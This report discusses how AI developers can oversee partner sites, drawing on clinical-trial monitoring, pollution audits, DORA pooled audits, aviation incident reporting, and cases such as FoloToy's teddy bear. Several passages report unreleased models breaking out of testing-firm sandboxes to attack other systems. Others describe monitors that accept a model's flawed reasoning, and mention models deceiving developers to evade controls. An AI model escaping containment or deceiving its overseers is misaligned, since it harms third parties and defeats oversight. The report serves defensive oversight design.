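In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with ordinary zero data retention for their internal applications. This is a notable concession, because Anthropic had called retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests, and it must now go without retention for some of the customers whose data is most sensitive. Anthropic can modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

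OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. By late November its product page listed the system as one of two parts of a package called Private Intelligence, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI测试“私密推理*. The other part, Private Inference, is in early testing with a few customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it would hide prompts from OpenAI, even during processing, by running the model in isolated hardware whose security customers can verify.

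This technology, *confidential computing*, could eventually help developers as well. Its central tool is *remote attestation*, in which a chip produces a signed statement of what software is running on it. Customers use it to check on OpenAI, but a developer could also use it to check that a testing firm is running the approved configuration, without seeing any data. It wouldn't show whether a network cable was plugged into the wrong socket. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

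### Why sampling records can miss a rare failure

A developer that can read a site's records still has to decide how many to read. In Anthropic's July search, 6 of 141,006 runs turned out to be bad. If a reviewer had looked at each run with probability *s*, the chance of looking at one or more of the bad ones would have been

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶

because (1 − *s*)⁶ is the chance of skipping all six. Reviewing 1% of the runs, or about 1,400, gives a chance of 6%. Reviewing 10%, or about 14,000, raises it to 47%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 39% of the runs, about 55,000 of them, and each of the bad ones contained 10 hours or more of activity.

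The formula assumes that the reviewer chooses each run independently and recognises every bad run they read, and either assumption could be wrong. A reviewer who read 10% of the runs but recognised only half of the bad ones would have a 26% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer picked 10% of the test scenarios instead of single runs, there would be only three bad scenarios to find, and the chance would be 27%. The formula also assumes that there were six bad runs in total, although Anthropic's first search was incomplete.

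Software can read every run, which helps a great deal even if it is unreliable. If a monitor detects half of bad runs and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one of six bad runs. The errors often aren't independent, because a monitor that accepts a model's mistaken reasoning in one run, as one of Anthropic's did, may accept it in every similar run.

Checking the configuration avoids most of this difficulty, because the fault was far more common than the harm it caused. A model broke into something in only a few runs, but the connection was also available in runs where nothing happened. If every test machine came from the same faulty template, trying to reach a website from any one of them, by the right route, would have revealed the problem. Even if only half the machines had the fault, five chosen at random would include a faulty one 97% of the time. The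 check also happens before the test, while even a perfect review of the records would have found the break-ins only after they happened.

This works when the danger comes from a setting that someone can test. It would not have helped at AISI, where staff had opened the network deliberately, and it would not help a bank if a thief had stolen the password to a correctly configured system. Misuse at a business customer can look like ordinary work, so detecting it depends more on monitoring across requests.

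### How drug companies oversee distant hospitals

Clinical trials offer better evidence on how closely to watch a distant site, because researchers have tested this question in experiments. A drug company or university that sponsors a trial depends on hospitals to enrol suitable patients, obtain their consent, give the treatment correctly and report side effects. Sponsors traditionally sent monitors to each hospital to compare the trial's data with patients' medical records, often line by line.

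The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers, adopted its *E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* in January 2025, and it took effect in the European Union that July. Under the guideline, sponsors should identify what matters most for patients' safety and for reliable results, and fit the monitoring to those risks. Monitors can visit the hospital or work remotely. Sponsors can also use *centralised monitoring*, in which trained staff analyse the data from all the hospitals together. Comparing hospitals this way makes it easy to notice one where every patient's blood pressure is a round number, or where nobody ever reports a side effect. The developer of the pharmacy's assistant could compare review times across pharmacies in the same way.

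The guideline also handles confidentiality differently from the AI schemes. The hospital keeps the medical records, but the sponsor's monitors can read the originals, and patients agree to this when they join the trial. Monitors must not do clinical work for the trial at the site they check. A bank could achieve similar independence by having its security department, rather than the team that built the agent, review the alerts. Consent would be harder to get, since the bank can't ask every client whose name might appear in a prompt.

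Brosteanu and colleagues tested whether frequent visits were worth their cost in the German ADAMON study, published in 2017 as *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned 213 hospitals and clinics in 11 academic trials to either extensive monitoring or lighter monitoring based on each trial's risks. Sites in the extensive group had 2.1 times as many visits, and monitors spent 2.7 times as long there. Independent auditors then checked 1,618 patients' records at 156 of the sites for major breaches of good practice.

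The additional visits made no detectable difference to the share of patients with a major breach, though the study's margin of error means they could have reduced it by up to about 8 percentage points. The lighter approach did not work well either, because auditors found at least one major breach for 62% of patients across the two groups, and for nearly all patients in some trials. Brosteanu and colleagues attribute this partly to complicated or needlessly specific trial rules, which more visits could not correct. A developer whose partners all break the same rule should likewise review the rule before sending more inspectors.

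In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen and colleagues (2020) went further and removed the visits altogether at some sites. Within START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment, they randomly assigned 99 sites to a yearly visit and 97 to none. All 196 had centralised monitoring and local checks twice a year. They counted participants with a serious problem, such as a missing consent, an enrolment that broke the rules, or an important medical event reported more than six months late.

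Such problems were found for 134 of 2,107 participants (6.4%) at the visited sites and 85 of 2,264 (3.8%) at the others. The difference is probably due to visiting monitors finding problems that the central and local checks had missed, rather than to the visits causing more errors. This is some evidence against relying on a site's own review, although most of the problems concerned consent, and nobody found altered or fraudulent data in either group.

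The visits cost more than $2 million. At the rate found without visits, the visited sites would have had about 79 participants with problems. The visits found 55 more, at a cost of at least $36,000 each. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to the trial. A developer might still find such visits worthwhile, since one overlooked fault at a testing firm can let a model attack an unrelated company.

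ADAMON's auditors used the same method at both groups of sites, so they could tell whether monitoring had prevented breaches. START mostly counted what the monitoring itself found, so it can't show whether the visits made anyone more careful. Hospitals in both trials reported data to a central office throughout, so neither trial tested what happens at a site that sends nothing back. A developer with a customer on a closed network receives no such data, so it has a stronger reason to visit than either trial's organisers had.

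## Inspecting and auditing partner sites

A visitor to a site can check things that never appear in the data it sends back, such as where a network cable leads or whether the engineer on the night shift can stop a test when asked. To send someone, a developer needs an *audit right*, a contractual or legal right to inspect a site operator's records, systems or premises. It then has to decide who inspects, who pays, whether to give notice, what to examine and who sees the results. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these choices in factories.

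### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire outside auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules limit an audit team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports. Even so, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

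Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit of this kind. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
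2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew these *back-checks* could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

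The other plants kept the old system, and towards the end of the second year the engineers made surprise visits to some of those too. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, where a reading attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

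The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain the result.

Pollution at the plants with the new arrangement also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits might have had much less effect if nobody had been willing to act on them.

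Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and even with checks, an auditor who needs the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient. A developer that copied only one part, such as the central fund, could not count on the same result.

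Emissions are also easier to measure than most things an AI auditor would check. Two auditors who test the same network should agree on whether it can reach the internet, but they may disagree about whether a pharmacist reads answers carefully enough. Back-checks will work best on findings like the network test, where auditors should agree.

### Training and familiarity

Clothing and electronics brands have long paid auditors to look for unsafe or illegal conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, carried out by one large company at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had audited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training,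 and when all its members were men.

Familiarity with a site could reduce the number of violations auditors record, because returning auditors tend to look again at what they noticed last time and may grow friendly with the managers. Experience in the job, by contrast, teaches auditors tricks, such as how to detect child labour when the factory has sent the children home for the day. A developer would therefore do best with well-trained auditors who keep changing sites, preferably in mixed teams.

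This evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment because the researchers did not assign auditors at random and had no second measurement of how many violations each factory really had. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may, for instance, be better run and have fewer violations. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where that explanation doesn't apply.

### Surprise visits and the Ali Enterprises fire

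In 2012, auditors certified that the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, as Short and colleagues recount. RINA, the Italian company that issued the certificate, had relied on a local firm for the inspection. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but the locked exits clearly breached the standard.

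The doors were locked on the day of the fire, but they may have been open on the day of the audit, since a factory that knows the date can unlock them beforehand. Even in Gujarat, only the back-checks were a surprise. Plants knew when the auditors were coming, and Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could have run its boilers more gently that day.

A testing firm could prepare for an audit much faster than a factory, because an engineer can start a clean, sealed copy of the test environment in minutes and show the auditor that copy. The auditor should therefore arrive while a real test is running and choose which machines to examine from a full list. Hospitals and banks can't let strangers in without warning, so the developer could announce those visits two days ahead but still choose which rooms, records and shifts to inspect.

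### Public results and binding repairs in Bangladesh

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. The brands that bought clothes from factories there came under intense pressure, and many signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Short and colleagues estimate that the promised improvements would cost brands hundreds of millions of dollars.

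The Accord hired its own engineers, who inspected more than 1,600 factories and published the results for each one, with a list of repairs and deadlines. Brands had to make sure the factory could afford the repairs. If a factory refused to make them, every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from it. Unions could also take a brand to arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016, which ended in settlements.

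By the Accord's own count, factories eventually corrected about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Factories were not assigned to the Accord at random, so it is hard to say how many of those repairs would have happened anyway. The Accord also dealt with fire, wiring and structural hazards, for which an engineer can specify the exact repair. Still, buyers learned from the Accord which staircase needed a fire door and who had to pay for it, whereas the certificate at Ali Enterprises showed them only that the factory had passed.

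Publishing a fault in a test network before it is fixed would help attackers. A developer could instead tell the site's other customers immediately and publish a summary after the repair or after 60 days, whichever comes first. Without the 60-day limit, the site operator could prevent publication by not fixing the fault.

### What audit rights AI developers hold

Developers' published terms let them ask customers questions, but a right to inspect is harder to find. Anthropic's terms for schools require the customer to answer reasonable requests for information to verify the customer's use of the service. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account and forbids uses that break OpenAI's policies. Clauses like these help a developer act on a violation it already suspects, but they don't entitle it to inspect a customer's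 operations, such as the online pharmacy's review queue.

The clearest inspection right is in OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, which lets a customer audit or inspect OpenAI to the extent that data protection law requires it. The customer must pay for the audit or inspection and have a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

Developers ask more of their own suppliers. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (June 2026) require subcontractors that handle its confidential data to maintain a set of safeguards and put a qualified person or team in charge of them. In August, OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with testing firms but did not mention inspecting their sites. Anthropic's August practices leave testers to verify their own sandboxes.

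Private contracts may go further. Irregular would find it hard to refuse an inspection if all four of the developers it worked for demanded one, though a defence ministry could easily refuse. A useful clause would let the developer send its own staff or an outside auditor, choose which systems to examine, speak privately with anyone on site and inspect subcontractors involved in the work. It would also let the developer share findings with other developers that use the same site.

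### Pooled audits under DORA

European banks have a similar problem, because many of them depend on the same few technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a financial firm to include audit rights in its contract with any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator must all be able to inspect the supplier, including on its premises.

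If hundreds of banks each inspected the same data centre, the supplier would have little time for other work. DORA's detailed rules therefore allow *pooled audits*, in which several customers of one supplier organise a joint audit and carry it out themselves or appoint someone to do it. Banks can also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, but for critical functions they can't rely on those alone indefinitely. Each bank still answers to its regulator for the risk, even if another bank's staff carried out the audit.

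An AI developer that sells to European banks may thus have to let its customers inspect it while holding no similar right over them. DORA doesn't apply to a contract between an AI developer and a testing firm, but developers could copy the method voluntarily. At a firm like Irregular, it might work in five steps:

1. The four developers agree on one list of questions about the firm's staff, networks, monitoring and subcontractors. Any of them can add a question.
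2. They pay equal shares into a fund, and an outside body draws the auditor by lot from an approved list.
3. The auditor examines the systems that all four share, then looks at each developer's own test environment separately.
4. All four receive the findings on shared systems. Only the developer concerned sees findings about its models.
5. If the auditor finds a fault that could let a model out, every developer hears about it within 24 hours.

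The fifth step could matter more than the savings, since Irregular's other customers learned of the open connection only in late July. The arrangement also addresses the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found, because the testing firm neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

Developers would need legal advice before sharing an audit report, because competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other. Limiting the report to safety faults, with nothing about prices, release dates or model abilities, should reduce the legal risk. Each developer would still need its own site check, as airlines do with their shared audit, IOSA.

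### Whether the White House commitments reach partner sites

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House did not announce a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

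The companies later agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January, but Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The accord also sets no technical standards for what auditors must test, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the companies' freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promise. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to worry about that freedom, because the factories there chose from certified auditors and still got false reports.

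The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that each company will monitor "its models during training and deployment" and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording could cover partner sites, since much deployment takes place there and the break-ins from Irregular's machines were this kind of access. But the promise concerns each company's own controls, and the quoted text doesn't mention customers, cloud companies or testing firms. A developer could therefore keep the promise even if its auditor never visited a partner site.

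The first agreements with outside assessors cover work inside the developer and do not involve inspecting customers or testing firms. On November 16, OpenAI announced four assessors and said their initial work would cover models "during training and internal use", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

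Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they still cannot access customer data, which would rule out much of an audit of customers' sites. METR's separate review of the summer's incidents is closer to a partner-site audit, but it also concerns the records Anthropic holds.

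The outside auditor could cover partner sites without visiting any. It could pick ten at random, ask the developer for proof of the last network test or procedure check at each, and report how many sites the developer had proof for. The board would then at least know whether anyone was overseeing the developer's partners.

### How independent the first assessors are

Anthropic is directly paying one of its assessors, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter arguing that assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition,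 because it and Anthropic also sell a product built around the coding tool Claude Code. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Terms on publication have improved since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Under the October agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public. Anthropic's less privileged assessors need its permission to publish. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

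OpenAI also has a say in whom the assessors meet. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of a research team.

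A developer auditing a partner should not accept the limits on access that a company might reasonably place on an assessor who works inside it for months and sees many of its legitimate secrets. If a testing firm's managers could choose whom the auditor met, the auditor might never speak to the engineer who knew about an open network.

### An audit plan for 40 sites

Suppose a developer has 40 partner sites and can make 48 visits a year. It sets aside 8 visits for back-checks, which leaves 40 to divide among the sites.

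Assume that serious faults appear at random and last until the next visit, when the auditor finds them. With *n* evenly spaced visits a year, a fault lasts 1/(2*n*) years on average. Let *w* stand for a site's risk, which is the number of new faults expected in a year multiplied by the harm each would do if it lasted a whole year. The expected yearly harm from the site is then

*H* = *w* / (2*n*)

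One more visit to a site reduces the harm there by roughly *w*/(2*n*²), where *w* is the site's risk and *n* is its number of visits. The best plan makes this reduction equal at every site, since otherwise moving a visit from one site to another would prevent more harm. The number of visits should therefore be proportional to the square root of the risk, so a site with 64 times the risk gets 8 times the visits.

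| Sites | Number | Relative risk of each | Visits to each | Visits a year | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firms that run unreleased models with reduced safeguards | 4 | 64 | 4 a year | 16 | None |
| Hospitals, vehicle depots, closed networks and customers such as the online pharmacy | 12 | 4 | 1 a year | 12 | 2 days |
| Customers with low-risk products | 24 | 1 | 1 every 2 years | 12 | 1 week |
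| Back-checks at sites from any group | 8 | – | – | 8 | None where the site allows it |

The risk figures are invented, and a real developer would have to estimate them from the kind of access, the safeguards in place and past faults. Errors in these estimates have a limited effect, because overestimating a site's risk by a factor of four only doubles its share of visits relative to the other sites. Visiting every site once would leave about twice as much expected harm as this plan. Visiting sites in direct proportion to their risk would do the same, because the low-risk sites would then go about eight years without a visit.

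Evenly spaced visits are easy to predict, so the developer picks a random date within each period. At a testing firm visited every quarter, this raises the average time a fault lasts before a visit finds it from 6.5 weeks to about 7.6, a small delay in exchange for visits that are harder to predict. If Irregular's machines were open to the internet from January and the auditor had tried the right route, this kind of schedule would on average have found the fault by about March.

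Four outside firms each make ten of the 40 regular visits. A lottery assigns the sites, and no firm visits the same site twice in a row. The developer pays a flat fee from a fund controlled by the designated person rather than the product or research teams, because those teams want their launches and tests to go ahead. Each report goes to the designated person and the board at the same time, and the site operator receives a copy.

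Another firm makes the back-checks within two weeks. If one of the four firms invented all ten of its reports, the eight selected for back-checks would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If it invented only one, the chance would be 20%, so the penalty for a false report has to be much larger than the fee for a visit. Settings can change in two weeks, so the first auditor saves a copy of the site's configuration and network logs to help the second distinguish a false report from a later change.

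At a testing firm, the auditor picks ten running machines from the full list, tries to reach the internet from each, and asks whoever is on duty to stop a test. At the pharmacy, the auditor draws 30 answers about doses from the past month and looks for the pharmacist's decision on each. On closed government networks, only people with security clearance can carry out the audit, and the ministry may refuse them. The developer would then visit another site instead and record that it has no independent evidence about the closed network.

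Sites still need the automatic network test before each run, but during a visit the auditor can check that the test exists and works by opening a connection on a spare machine and seeing whether the run is blocked. After a year, the developer revises the risk figures. If auditors found serious faults at 3 of the 12 low-risk sites they visited, about 6 of all 24 low-risk sites probably have one, and the group needs more visits than planned.

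## Getting incidents reported and enforcing the terms

Even a testing firm that an auditor visits every quarter is unsupervised for most of the year, and a low-risk customer may go two years without a visit. Between visits, the developer depends on the site operator to report what goes wrong. The law rarely requires an operator to do this, and an operator that reports its own mistake may lose the contract.

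### Who must report to whom

Under the EU AI Act, a *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, which applies to companies that train the largest AI models, has a narrower reporting trigger, the *critical safety incident*.

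| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | Postponed with the other high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | In practice, waits for the same dates |
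| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |

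The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Developers that sign it promise a first report within 2 days for disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

The two laws count their 15-day reporting deadlines from different events. For high-risk systems, the EU deadline runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If an employer using the system waits 12 days before telling the provider, the provider may have only three left. Under SB 53, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline comes later if a partner delays telling the developer. This gives a developer that would rather not report a small incentive to ask its partners less about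 incidents.

Neither law requires a testing firm to report anything, unless the firm is also a developer or deployer. SB 53 leaves out many incidents that a developer would want to hear about. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-ins from Irregular's machines injured nobody, so the developers probably had no duty to report them in California. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits them better, though a developer might dispute whether a test of an unreleased model counts.

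### What the contract must add

A developer that wants a testing firm to report incidents has to put that duty in the contract. The pharmacy's duty table gave the head pharmacist 24 hours to report a harmful answer. The clause for a testing firm needs more detail, because a model there may still be attacking someone. The time limits here are invented.

1. The firm reports a suspected incident without waiting to confirm it.
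2. If a model may have left the permitted area, the engineer on duty stops the run and calls the developer's emergency number within an hour. Other incidents need a written report within 24 hours.
3. The firm preserves the logs and the test environment until the developer has copied them.
4. Every month, the firm lists near misses, such as an open connection that no model used.
5. The firm tells every other developer with models on the affected system within 24 hours. The confidentiality clause makes an exception for this.
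6. The firm's subcontractors accept the same duties.
7. The developer tells the firm about relevant faults that it discovers elsewhere.

The fifth item is easy to forget because developers usually want testing firms to say as little as possible about their work. A strict confidentiality clause could stop a firm from warning a second developer about a fault that the first one found. The seventh item matters because the site operator may be the last to learn of a problem. For example, Irregular learned about the open connection from Anthropic.

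### Why operators stay silent

A firm can break a reporting clause and hope that nobody notices. Suppose a testing firm finds that a model briefly reached the internet. If it tells the developer, the developer will pause the work for five days, which will cost the firm $100,000. If it says nothing and the developer finds out, the firm will lose a contract worth $1 million. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence costs the firm $300,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper. With a 5% chance, silence costs only $50,000 on average, so the firm saves money by keeping quiet.

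The developer would do better to keep paying the firm during a pause that follows a prompt and honest report than to raise the penalty. The firm would then gain nothing from staying silent, even when discovery is unlikely. An unscrupulous firm might report trivial faults to get a paid week off, so the developer should cap the number of paid pause days each year.

Incidents also go unreported for reasons other than money. A written report can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing until they have investigated. Employees may fear for their own jobs, like the seafarers who told Bhattacharya that they kept quiet about mistakes. People also fail to report events that they don't recognise as incidents. A pharmacist who corrects a model's wrong dose before it goes out may consider this an ordinary part of the job, although the developer would want to know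 about the mistake.

### What pilots get in return for a report

On December 1, 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

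The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant fills in a form describing what happened, with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the person for more details. They then send back the strip, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details from the report before it enters a public database. If the report describes a continuing danger, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can correct it.

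The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who filed a report within 10 days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no other violation in the past five years. The stamped strip proves that the report was on time.

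ASRS is good at revealing hazards and poor at measuring how common they are, because people choose whether to report.

AI developers could copy the aviation arrangement, but anonymity would work less well. An aviation report could come from any of hundreds of thousands of people, while only a handful of firms test unreleased models, so a developer could often guess which firm had written a report. Protection from punishment would therefore matter more. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but a neutral body for AI could not stop a developer from dropping a firm that admits to a mistake, so each developer would have to promise in its contracts not to do this. An AI scheme would also need its own rule about crimes, because a model that breaks into a stranger's computer may do something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. A scheme that excluded every such case would miss the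 most important reports.

### From a warning to a court

When a site breaks the terms, the developer needs responses that are stronger than a warning but short of ending the contract. If termination is its only penalty, it will tolerate small violations, and the site will learn that they have no consequences. The next table applies five steps to the online pharmacy, again with invented triggers.

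| Step | Example of a trigger | What the developer does | What the pharmacy must show to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The quality manager skips a monthly test with planted wrong doses | Sends written notice with a 10-day deadline | The results of the missed test |
| Tighter limits | Pharmacists approve most answers in under two seconds | Caps dose answers at the number pharmacists can properly read | Normal review times for 30 days |
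| Suspension | A wrong dose reaches a customer | Blocks the assistant at once | A cause, a correction and a new test that the developer observes |
| Withdrawal | The pharmacy falsifies its review records | Ends the contract, with 30 days to export records | A new application after a year |
| Legal action | The pharmacy returns under another company's name | Asks a court for an order and damages | – |

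A developer can skip steps when the danger is immediate. It should treat suspension as a precaution, as a hospital does when it takes a machine out of use before anyone knows why it failed. If the pharmacy sees every suspension as a punishment, it will be slower to report the next wrong dose.

The middle steps require control over the servers, so a developer that has handed over a copy of its model can only send a warning, withhold new versions or go to court. A developer that has an off switch should test it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, calls an authority to stop "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

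Courts are slow, and a developer may not want its own records read out at a trial. It could also be sued. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on November 16, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair. A developer that records each warning and suspension can at least show what it did about a careless partner.

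### How OpenAI cut off a toy maker

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. On November 13, 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published the results of its conversations with Kumma and other AI toys. AFP reported that in conversations lasting up to an hour, the bear explained sex positions and asked about the user's sexual preferences. It also described how to find and light matches, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

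OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. It said that its rules against sexualising or endangering minors apply to every developer that uses its API, and that "we monitor and enforce them", according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. But the suspension came after PIRG's report, and this timing suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had either missed such conversations or not led to action. Such monitoring is difficult because the same conversation about sex can be acceptable in an app for adults and a violation in a teddy bear. PIRG found the problem without special access, and OpenAI could have asked what FoloToy was selling, then bought a bear and talked to it.

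FoloToy also stopped selling all its AI toys and told PIRG that it had begun a full safety audit. Less than two weeks after the report, Kumma was back on sale. The company said it had added safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News.

OpenAI's models seem to have returned just as quickly. Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model, in the web portal where customers choose the bear's AI model. This is weak evidence, because the portal could list a model that no longer works or one that FoloToy reaches through a reseller. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports could be right if Coze was the new default and GPT-5.1 was an option.

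If OpenAI did restore access, the only public evidence that the bear was safe was FoloToy's own assurances, though OpenAI may have seen more in private. It would have been better to let the bear return only after PIRG or another outside tester had repeated the hour-long conversations with the corrected version and published the results.

OpenAI's suspension was easy to carry out and did little harm, because children could go without a talking bear for two weeks. It probably encouraged FoloToy to take its toys off the market and review them. But if Coze did replace OpenAI's model, the suspension also moved some of the bear's conversations to a supplier whose rules OpenAI does not set.

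### How the Pentagon cut off Anthropic

The Department of War was a much stronger customer. It had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. The department made its demand for "all lawful uses" that autumn, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

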